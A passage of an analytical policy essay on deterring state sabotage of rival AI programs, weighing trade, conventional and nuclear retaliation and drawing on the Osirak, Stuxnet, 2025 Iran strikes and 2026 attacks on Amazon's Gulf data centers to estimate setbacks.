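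A state whose AI program has just been disabled is poorly placed to sabotage the attacker's program in return, because the attacker has prepared for this. It may have a much better chance of retaliating successfully at sea or through trade.

Lindsay and Gartzke also separate two uses of military power, which they call winning and warning. Cyberattacks can help a state win, but they are poor warnings because they depend on secrecy. Nuclear weapons are good warnings because every government knows that they exist and roughly what they would do, but they are poor tools for winning because hardly anyone would want to fight a nuclear war.

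Nuclear forces are the best candidate for a second strike in other respects too. The major nuclear powers have spent decades working to meet Wohlstetter's requirements for a retaliatory force, and sabotaging an AI project destroys no warheads. The threat of nuclear retaliation also deters a country with little AI of its own. In the earlier example, the smallest prize that justified an attack fell from more than 11 units to about 2 when the attacker had little AI to lose. If a nuclear reply would do 10,000 units of damage, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it adds 10 units to the attacker's expected loss. That raises the threshold back above 11, even for an attacker with no AI.

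That result depends on the attacker taking a very small probability seriously, and a confident government might treat it as zero. Lindsay and Gartzke do think that fear of nuclear retaliation already strongly discourages catastrophic cyberattacks on infrastructure, but sabotage of an AI project might fall well short of that severity.

### Clarity and proportion

Under MAD, the retaliation resembled the attack, and both sides knew what a missile launch meant. A reply in another domain is easier to misread. Lindsay and Gartzke describe a 2010 Pentagon working group that discussed the problem. With new capabilities, states had no record of past use and no common norms about what was appropriate or proportionate, so one side's attempt to calm a crisis might provoke the other to strike first. Lewis, in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*, adds that an opponent may misinterpret a threat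 or not feel threatened by it.

Proportionality is hard to judge when retaliation is in a different domain, because the losses have no common measure. A gigawatt data center costs about $29 billion, and an American aircraft carrier of the newest class cost about $13 billion to build. By replacement cost, sinking two carriers would be slightly less than a proportionate response to the loss of one data center. But it would endanger the lives of some 9,000 sailors, whereas an attack on a data center at night might kill nobody.

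*Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince 2015) describes a 2014 seminar at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. One suggestion was to picture a separate escalation ladder for each domain, side by side like the bars on a graphic equalizer, and work out which rungs are roughly equal. Participants also asked whether governments should judge an attack by its method or its consequences. The United States had a military purpose when it bombed Iraq's electric grid in 1991, but critics judged the attack by what it did to civilians.

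The two sides could also disagree about the severity of an attack on a power plant that supplies a data center. The saboteur might regard it as a limited move against one AI project. If the plant also supplied a city, the victim might see an attack on its population and respond accordingly. Hendrycks prefers sabotaging power plants to striking data centers with missiles because he considers the plants a milder target, but attacking them may be more likely to provoke retaliation outside AI.

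### Trade

China showed in 2025 how much economic retaliation can achieve. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. On April 4, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short, and in May Ford stopped making one of its SUVs for a week. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. The two governments agreed on a truce in June, and both sets of exports began to resume.

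A second round that autumn involved AI more directly. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, closing a route through which Chinese firms could obtain advanced technology. On October 9 Beijing added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It also said it would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and halved one of its tariffs.

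China had therefore persuaded Washington to suspend a technology restriction by threatening the US supply of magnets. The mines, refineries and licensing offices behind that threat would survive the loss of every data center in China. A government can also tighten export licenses gradually and loosen them again, so it runs much less risk of war than it would with missiles.

Trade has serious limits as a second strike, though. The United States hit back both times, and both rounds ended in a deal. A saboteur that expected the same would plan for a few months of shortages followed by negotiations, which may seem acceptable in exchange for overtaking a rival in AI. It could also stockpile supplies before attacking. The threat also weakens with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that the next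 Chinese embargo would hurt less.

A state can make stronger trade threats when the other side still buys a lot from it. An American threat to withhold advanced chips means little if China cannot buy them anyway. Selling China more chips would give the United States something to withhold, but it would also help the Chinese program catch up. Russia is the hardest case because it has the least AI to lose and less trade left to lose than most countries. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022 and have added sanctions ever since.

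An attacker can also use trade restrictions. According to Vince's notes, Stuxnet gave economic sanctions more time to take effect by delaying Iran's enrichment of uranium. A state that had sabotaged a rival's data centers could similarly prolong the setback by withholding materials the rival needed to rebuild them.

### Conventional force

Conventional retaliation would usually hurt sooner than an embargo. In its 2011 strategy for cyberspace, which Lindsay and Gartzke quote, the White House reserved the right to respond by military means as well as diplomatic, informational and economic ones. A missile aimed at a port or an air base is more dependable than a cyberattack on a network whose owner is expecting one. Mazarr doubted that conventional forces could hit hundreds of AI-related targets, but a state that only wants to punish its attacker can choose a few valuable ones.

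Ground troops can make a more believable threat than aircraft or warships. Lindsay and Gartzke point out that aircraft and warships can leave as easily as they arrive, so an opponent may doubt that they will fight. Soldiers on the ground can't quickly escape an attack, which is why American troops in Europe and South Korea have worked as a tripwire. Troops could serve the same purpose at data centers that American companies build abroad, such as those in the Gulf. Washington would find it much harder to overlook an attack that killed American soldiers stationed beside a data center than one that destroyed only Amazon's servers.

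A nuclear power might mistake retaliation for an attack on its nuclear forces. The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, describes a Chinese missile, the DF-26, that can carry nuclear warheads and also make precise attacks on ships and land targets. If the United States bombed a DF-26 base in response to sabotage, Beijing might think it was losing part of its nuclear deterrent.

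The attacker may also care more about the outcome than the victim does. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told officers at the National War College in May 2026 that American strategy could not assume a favorable balance of resolve. *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026), the published speech, says the balance may favor the adversary in many plausible conflicts, especially close to the adversary's territory. Colby was not discussing data centers, but an American reply to Chinese sabotage would probably take place near China, where Chinese forces are strongest.

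Destroying a country's data centers would also make its conventional forces somewhat less effective if they used models running there to choose targets or plan supplies. A separate reserve of models and chips, like the one suggested for hackers, would reduce this risk. Ships and missiles that worked before the armed forces adopted AI should still work without it, though perhaps less well against an enemy that still has AI.

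### What nuclear doctrine says about attacks on infrastructure

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. According to the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the country, its allies and its partners. These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The review adds that the United States keeps some ambiguity about exactly what would lead to a nuclear response.

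NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, considers this unprecedented because the previous review, in 2010, mentioned extreme circumstances without giving these examples. Pentagon officials presented the new wording as a clarification of long-standing policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine read it at the time as covering a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid, and Wildeford and Delaney read it similarly.

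The passage defines attacks by what they hit and does not mention cyberattacks or data centers. Whether sabotage counts as such an attack would therefore depend heavily on the method. Quietly spoiling a training run from the inside would hardly count as an attack on the civilian population or infrastructure. Cutting off power to a data center and the surrounding city might count, and so might destroying several large data centers if hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on them. The more an economy depends on AI, the stronger the case for calling its data centers vital infrastructure.

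It is not entirely clear how much of the 2018 wording still applies. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the list of examples and referred to deterring nuclear attack and "a narrow range" of other high-consequence attacks. In March 2026 Colby told senators that he planned no new formal review and called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

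Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical state or military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. It also allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. China, by contrast, has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances.

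| State | Non-nuclear attacks that could bring a nuclear response | Sabotage of an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Significant attacks on population or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command (2018 wording) | Could qualify if the wider damage were severe |
| Russia | Attacks on infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response, or conventional aggression that critically threatens the state | Would qualify only if it disabled nuclear forces or was part of a larger war |
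| China | None | Would not qualify |

Under the two countries' stated policies, only the American program has much nuclear protection against sabotage. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its doctrine doesn't threaten nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on its data centers. American officials might not trust that promise, however, and their distrust gives China some protection beyond what its stated policy provides.

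### A pledge of massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept a sabotage standoff. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked its AI projects. It would also harden the projects and make it difficult for an enemy to learn how advanced they were, where to strike and how the United States might respond. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but add that it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and isn't obviously riskier than a sabotage standoff without agreed red lines.

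A pledge deters because the attacker knows what will follow, so the strategy weakens its own pledge by keeping the response vague. If the projects are hidden, a saboteur may also not know which buildings the pledge covers, and the victim may have to reveal what it has lost to justify a massive response.

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced that it would rely mainly on its capacity for massive retaliation to answer communist aggression. Critics objected that nobody would believe such a threat over a small war in Asia, and the Kennedy administration replaced the policy with a wider range of responses. Lindsay and Gartzke likewise argue that massive retaliation today may protect a civilization from direct attack but has little bearing on cyber conflict or tariff disputes.

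A saboteur could exploit this by keeping each attack small. Ten attacks that each delayed the victim by a month would do as much harm as one that delayed it by ten months, but none of them alone would seem to justify a war. Abecassis thought that a racing state could approach a red line in steps too small to retaliate against, and a saboteur can do the same with a red line meant to protect data centers.

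### Whether anyone would believe a nuclear threat

A president deciding whether to answer sabotage with nuclear weapons would weigh a setback of some months against the loss of American cities. Russia and China both have a secure second strike, or something close to it, and would be much more likely to retaliate for a nuclear attack than the United States would be to launch one over data centers. Mutual assured destruction therefore protects the saboteur as well as the victim. Each side's nuclear forces deter the other from using nuclear weapons, which leaves room for attacks below the nuclear level.

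Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over its invasion of Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. They expect a nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea to lack credibility for the same reason. Americans have more at stake when their own soil is attacked, but an attack that kills nobody and delays a commercial product may not feel very different to the public from an invasion of another country.

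Colby seems to share the doubt. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that strategic nuclear options could "result in a catastrophe whose costs are way out of proportion" to the matter in dispute. He said it was more likely that political leaders would refuse to use them. He wants smaller options that a president might choose. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a nuclear strategy review that he and Correll are leading, which will emphasize tactical weapons for regional crises where American stakes are, in Colby's word, "non-existential".

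Threatening to answer sabotage with a small nuclear weapon is more credible than threatening to use a large one, but probably still not credible enough. Congressional supporters of a larger arsenal contend that limited threats work only if the United States also dominates at higher levels of escalation, since otherwise the enemy can reply in kind or escalate further. Colby has acknowledged that neither the United States nor China can dominate absolutely. In testimony that Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby says the additional options are meant to deter or respond to "a nuclear contingency", and sabotage of a data center is not a nuclear contingency.

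The review may also do little to warn rivals. In nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), the critic Joe Cirincione quotes Colby as saying that it is not meant to be public. Rivals will learn something from the weapons the United States builds, but not whether Washington would fight a nuclear war over a data center.

The saboteur can make threats outside AI too. If the victim threatens the saboteur's ports, the saboteur can threaten the victim's in return. Hendrycks and colleagues note that states could make such threats long before a dangerous project goes online. Retaliation outside AI helps a victim most where the victim has a clear advantage, as China does in rare earths. Where the two sides are evenly matched, the outcome depends largely on which cares more.

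As with reciprocal sabotage, the threat should deter a government that merely wants to get ahead more than one that fears permanent domination. The threat of nuclear retaliation could in principle deter both, since no government gains from a war that destroys it, but only if they believed the threat.

### Whether advanced AI could disable a nuclear arsenal

All of this assumes that nuclear forces remain able to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks they might not. Goldstein and Salib recount his argument that a superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, besides finding submarines and improving missile defense, AI might locate mobile missile launchers or confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

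Like James Fearon, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment are more skeptical. Their interview, published by 80,000 Hours as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), goes through the main possibilities:

- **Submarines.** They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and the sound of a quiet submarine is faint against the noise of waves and shipping. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys.
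- **Mobile launchers.** These are more exposed, since AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images and could greatly shrink the area to search. The owner can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers and move the real ones at night or under cloud.
- **Missile defense.** Decoys cost less than interceptors, so the side that is retaliating has the economic advantage.
- **Command systems.** Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattacks on these as perhaps the most plausible route. Even a delay might give an attacker time to destroy launchers and submarines. But Britain gives its submarine commanders sealed letters with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could launch a retaliatory strike after its leaders were dead.

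To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find almost all of a state's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the state has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60% of the time. At 99%, the attacker still misses at least one submarine about one time in ten, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Assuming independence could overstate the difficulty, because a breakthrough that revealed one submarine might well reveal the others.

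If an attack destroyed 95% of a country's entire arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly what China had in 2025, 30 would survive. That is more than Wohlstetter's twenty surviving missiles, and each would probably be far more accurate. Since nobody could test such an attack beforehand, a president would have to risk the country on an AI system's prediction that it would work.

Speed is the weak point in this reassuring picture. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If AI moves faster, there will be periods when an arsenal is vulnerable. He and Lalwani think military bureaucracies and the need for testing would slow even a state with very advanced AI. That seems right for new fleets of drones and underwater sensors, which have to be built. It is less reassuring about software that analyzes existing satellite images, because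 a state could adopt it without its rivals noticing.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that threatened states might let more people order a launch, or set their missiles to fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Such measures would preserve the ability to retaliate but make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

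The danger also depends on whose AI program has been sabotaged. If a state that is behind disables the leader's program and then stops its own, neither is likely to acquire an AI that can find submarines for some time, and both arsenals stay safe. If the leader disables a follower's program to protect its lead, the follower has to protect its arsenal against an opponent whose AI keeps improving. A follower that disables the leader's program and continues its own could pose the same threat to the former leader a year later, while the former leader is still waiting for replacement electrical transformers.

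How much a state loses along with its AI program also depends on whether its nuclear arsenal is safe from advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world. It might win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions, but it could not safely invade them. The loser would then have no good reason to start a nuclear war over its data centers. If advanced AI could disarm the loser, its survival would be at stake and its nuclear threats would be more credible. But it would have to act before the rival's AI was ready, while its own missiles still worked. It might therefore have to start a nuclear war based on a forecast of what that AI would be able to do.

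## How long attacks have set programs back

The earlier examples used invented setbacks of three, ten or twelve months. No state is publicly known to have disabled a rival's leading AI project, so real figures have to come from attacks on other targets. Three attacks on nuclear programs and one on commercial data centers give some evidence about whether sabotage ends a program, delays it or makes its owner try harder.

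Any estimate of a setback compares what happened after an attack with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so experts who agree about the damage can still disagree by years about the delay.

| Attack | Damage | What survived | Recovery | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | The whole reactor | Scientists and money | Iraq never rebuilt it, but came close to a bomb by another route within a decade | Good evidence on the aftermath, little agreement on the setback |
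| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges | Nearly nine-tenths of the centrifuges, and materials for more | New machines within months | Fair on the damage, poor on the total delay |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | The main enrichment plants | Possibly most of the enriched uranium, and perhaps a new plant | Unknown | Poor, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
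| Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers, from March 2026 | Two of three zones in the Emirates at first, and later the whole Bahrain region | Most customers' data, and Amazon's sites elsewhere | Overnight for some customers, more than six months for the buildings | Good on timing, poor on how many machines Amazon lost |

### Osirak and the program that followed it

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid was a complete success if judged by physical damage alone.

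Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program, which it had not had before. The attack also forced the Iraqis onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Their program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that preventive attacks can raise the long-term risk that the target acquires nuclear weapons.

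According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times the scientists and money of the old effort to a new one at Tuwaitha, where Osirak had stood, and by 1987 his scientists had begun work on the weapon itself. The new effort was also much better hidden, and The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that its size surprised UN inspectors when they arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

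How far Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor set Iraq back depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Iraq went without a bomb for the ten years after the raid, but it might not have built one in that time anyway. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq trying. In that case the reactor would not have produced a bomb, and the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. If Iraq could have deceived its suppliers, it might have had a bomb during the 1980s, and the raid delayed it by several years. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb and less money to spend on one.

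The American political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which the military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less secure. This doesn't always happen. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria never rebuilt it. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that such strikes may halt a program temporarily but do not always produce the desired result, and that they can drive the work underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

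Iraq could increase its nuclear effort tenfold after the attack on Osirak because it had been doing so little before. A company already racing to build superintelligence can't expand like that, because it is already buying nearly all the chips and electricity it can get. A government that had been content with ordinary AI services could respond much more like Iraq. Osirak is therefore a stronger warning against sabotaging a state that is holding back than against sabotaging one that is already racing. An attacker that mistook a restrained rival for a racing one might start the race it was trying to prevent.

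### Stuxnet's thousand centrifuges

The computer worm Stuxnet attacked Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The worm made the centrifuges spin too fast, and many broke.

The Christian Science Monitor reported from inspectors' records that Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, the most up to then. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from such records that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway, but Albright and colleagues had not expected so many losses.

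Iran had replaced the machines before security researchers publicly identified Stuxnet in June 2010, but its troubles continued. In November 2010 it temporarily stopped enriching uranium at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) called the halt mysterious in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* and thought Stuxnet might explain it.

Estimates of the total delay differ widely. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* reports that some Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while other assessments note that centrifuge activity recovered quickly.

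The broken centrifuges alone cannot explain the higher estimate of 18 months. A plant that loses 11.5% of its machines for a year falls about 1.4 months behind in output, so it would have to leave them broken for 13 years to fall 18 months behind. The officials must have counted other effects, such as centrifuges Iran would otherwise have added and time engineers spent looking for the fault.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), a Washington nonprofit that monitors nuclear programs, reported that Iran turned off many more centrifuges than it lost to the Stuxnet worm. It also tracked how much enriched uranium Iran's Natanz plant produced from each kilogram of uranium gas. This ratio rose after the attack, but by October 2011 it was back at about its level in the summer of 2009, just before Stuxnet probably reached the plant. This can be read as a full recovery, or as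 a sign that the attack worked, because Iran's centrifuges were no more efficient after two years.

A second attack of the same size might have done more harm. CBS News reported that Iran was thought to have limited supplies of some metals it needed for new centrifuges, so each replacement reduced its reserves. David Albright also thought the discovery had hurt the Iranians' confidence.

An AI developer that lost 11.5% of its chips would recover much faster. Engineers could remove the faulty machines, load the latest checkpoint and continue with the rest. A training run with 90 days left would then take about 102 days. A worm would do far more harm by corrupting the model unnoticed, which could force the developer to discard months of training.

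### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Their strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except possibly one at Isfahan that Iran had declared only the day before the campaign began. Israel also killed more than ten nuclear scientists, which deprived the program of some of its expertise.

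Officials disagreed about the setback almost immediately. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at a few months in a leaked preliminary assessment. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. In early July, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell estimated the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had delayed an Iranian bomb by many years, and that the delay could continue indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

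These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding a whole program. They also depend on different assumptions about what survived.

#### Why the uranium matters so much

Before the strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb normally needs around 90%, but most of the work comes at the beginning, when a plant has to separate a little uranium-235 from a great deal of everything else. By the standard formula, making 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium takes roughly 4,800 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but fewer than 60 starting from uranium already at 60%.

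If Iran had a small hidden plant that could do 900 units of enrichment work a year, which might require fewer than 200 of its more advanced centrifuges, it could make enough uranium for one bomb in about three weeks using the surviving stock, compared with more than five years starting from natural uranium. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. The whole stock would be enough for about ten bombs, and it is easy to move because the containers are about the size of scuba tanks.

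Like enriched uranium, a nearly finished AI model stores the results of work done with equipment that an attacker may since have destroyed. Say a training run needs 100 days at a large data center, and a missile destroys the building after day 95. If the developer has a current checkpoint and a surviving site one-tenth the size that can run the model, it can finish in 50 days. Starting again there would take 1,000 days. A saboteur who relies on missiles therefore has reason to attack early in a training run, when the developer has less to save. An attacker might bury or capture uranium, but a developer can keep copies of a checkpoint in many places.

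#### Seventeen months later

The IAEA had planned to inspect the new Isfahan plant on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began, but by November 2026 it still had not visited. The agency told member states in a confidential report that it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material (described in Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in 2025. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed that June.

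The status of Iran's enriched uranium is just as uncertain. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore access for inspections because nobody had verified the stockpile. Iranian officials rejected proposals to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

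Seventeen months after the strikes, outsiders still cannot say which of the original estimates was closest. Even the shortest could be right, because Iran might have been able to restart enrichment within months and chosen to wait. The new war that began in February 2026 makes the question harder to settle, because if Iran takes until 2028 to rebuild its plants, analysts will have to decide how much of the delay each war caused.

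The attackers also lost much of their ability to monitor the program. Inspectors visited the main enrichment plants until the bombing, and Iran has kept them out of those plants ever since. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could expect a similar loss, since the victim would probably expel foreign staff, restrict communications and stop publishing research. The attacker would then know less about its rival when deciding whether to attack again.

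### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other organizations. Another drone landed near a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Stack, a technology news site, described this as apparently the first physical attack on a data center of one of the largest cloud companies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

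#### When the backup is within range too

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, and other data centers can usually take over if one fails (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). In the Emirates, the attack seriously impaired two of the three zones at once. The company's status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, show that the third kept working, though some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two.

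Dividing computing among three zones works well against accidents. If each zone independently fails on one day in a hundred, at least two will fail on the same day only about three days in 10,000. But an enemy with enough drones can aim at two zones on the same day. The zones also have to be close together to exchange data quickly, which puts all of them within range of the same weapons.

The drones damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that cooling systems also failed. An attacker can evidently ruin many servers without hitting them directly.

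#### From "prolonged" to "unable to restore"

AWS's forecasts became steadily gloomier as the year went on:

- **Early March.** The company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).
- **Late April.** After further strikes in March and early April, it told customers that restoration would take several months. Tom's Hardware noted that a shortage of chips could slow the work, and that an uneasy truce made it risky to start.
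- **July.** Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* pointed out that the Bahrain region was already out of service. Satellite images later showed damage to two data centers there, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.
- **Mid-September.** AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones.

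TechSpot's *US-Iran war permanently damaged Amazon's AWS infrastructure in the Middle East* (2026) reported that AWS was still trying to recover the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had worked normally in early March. In a statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure, although some headlines suggested it had abandoned the sites. The company said it would give an update in the coming months but gave no completion date.

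Many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Careem, a ride-hailing company based in Dubai, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by September, after restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Customers who could do neither had lost any data they stored only in the zones that AWS could not restore.

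Data residency rules gave some customers a legal reason to keep all their data in one country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes their choice between risking the loss of their data to a missile and risking a fine for storing a copy abroad. A national AI program would have a similar problem with its weights, because each extra copy makes it less likely that an attack will destroy every copy but gives spies another place to steal the weights from.

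#### How much this says about an AI program

AWS's experience shows that data centers can stay out of action for more than half a year after an attack by fairly small weapons. The company had plenty of money, with $220 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, but it was trying to repair buildings in a place that Iran kept attacking, and it could serve its customers from elsewhere. A government that had lost its main AI site would have a stronger reason to hurry and might be able to rebuild farther from the enemy. But it might also face heavier missiles and an opponent determined to stop the repairs.

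An AI developer would find it harder than Careem did to move its work to another site. AWS has 39 regions, so other sites had room for the displaced customers. A leading training run can occupy a large part of its owner's chips, and there may be no other site with enough free chips to take it. The customers' quick recovery is therefore a better guide to how soon a developer could offer its existing models again than to how soon it could resume training a new one.

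The strikes may also have delayed data centers they did not hit. Tech Newsday reports that Pure Data Centre Group paused planned investments in the region. OpenAI had expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but well over a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That delay may have other causes. Still, scaring investors away from new sites could slow a program for longer than the physical damage does.

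### Measured against a six-month lead

In 1981 Israel wanted to keep Iraq from ever having nuclear weapons. It was not racing Iraq to build them, since by most accounts it already had them. A delay of a few months was therefore worth little unless Israel could keep repeating it. But a state six months behind in AI may need to delay the leader only once, by a little more than six months, to get ahead.

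By that standard, some attacks that look like failures against a nuclear program would be nearly enough to win an AI race. A setback of four months, which fits the Defense Intelligence Agency's view of the June 2025 strikes, would leave the leader two months ahead. Parnell's estimate of one to two years would put the leader six to 18 months behind. A delay like the one Stuxnet caused would hardly change who led if Iran lost only the output of the broken centrifuges, but it would put the leader behind if the Obama officials were right.

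The cases therefore give a would-be saboteur little assurance. If it thought setbacks of four months and 18 months were equally likely, it would give itself an even chance of overtaking a leader six months ahead. It might not learn for a long time whether the attack had succeeded, and by then the leader could have recovered or retaliated. Those odds might deter a cautious government, but one that expected to lose the race anyway might accept them.

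A larger effort by the victim would also take time to make up the lost ground. Suppose an attack stops a program for *S* months, and its owner then works faster than before by a fraction *g*. The program gets back to where it would have been after

*S*(1 + *g*) / *g*

months, counting from the attack. After a 12-month stoppage, a program that works 25% faster needs five years to catch up, and one that doubles its speed needs two. If the attacker is a year from superintelligence, neither will catch up in time. Iraq had about a decade to respond to Osirak. MAIM's defenders hope that their standoff will last for years, and over that period a saboteur would have more reason to fear a response like Iraq's.

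## Whether a sabotaged state would retaliate

A threat of retaliation deters sabotage only if the attacker expects the victim to notice the attack, work out who was responsible and hit back. A missile strike on a data center is obvious and fairly easy to trace, but a hacker's tampering may be hard to detect and trace. Governments have also sometimes done nothing even when they knew who had attacked them.

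### Working out who did it

Investigators of a cyberattack usually begin by comparing the malicious code with earlier samples, tracing the servers it contacted, and looking at the attackers' working hours and language settings. A careful attacker can fake all of this evidence. In February 2018, hackers working for Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea using malware that resembled North Korean code.

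Governments can also intercept the suspects' messages or break into their networks. This can produce much stronger evidence, but a government that publishes it may lose its source. Officials may therefore be sure who attacked them but unable to prove it to allies or the public.

The table shows how long the US government took to formally blame another state after six well-known cyberattacks came to light.

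| Attack | State blamed | Time to formal accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
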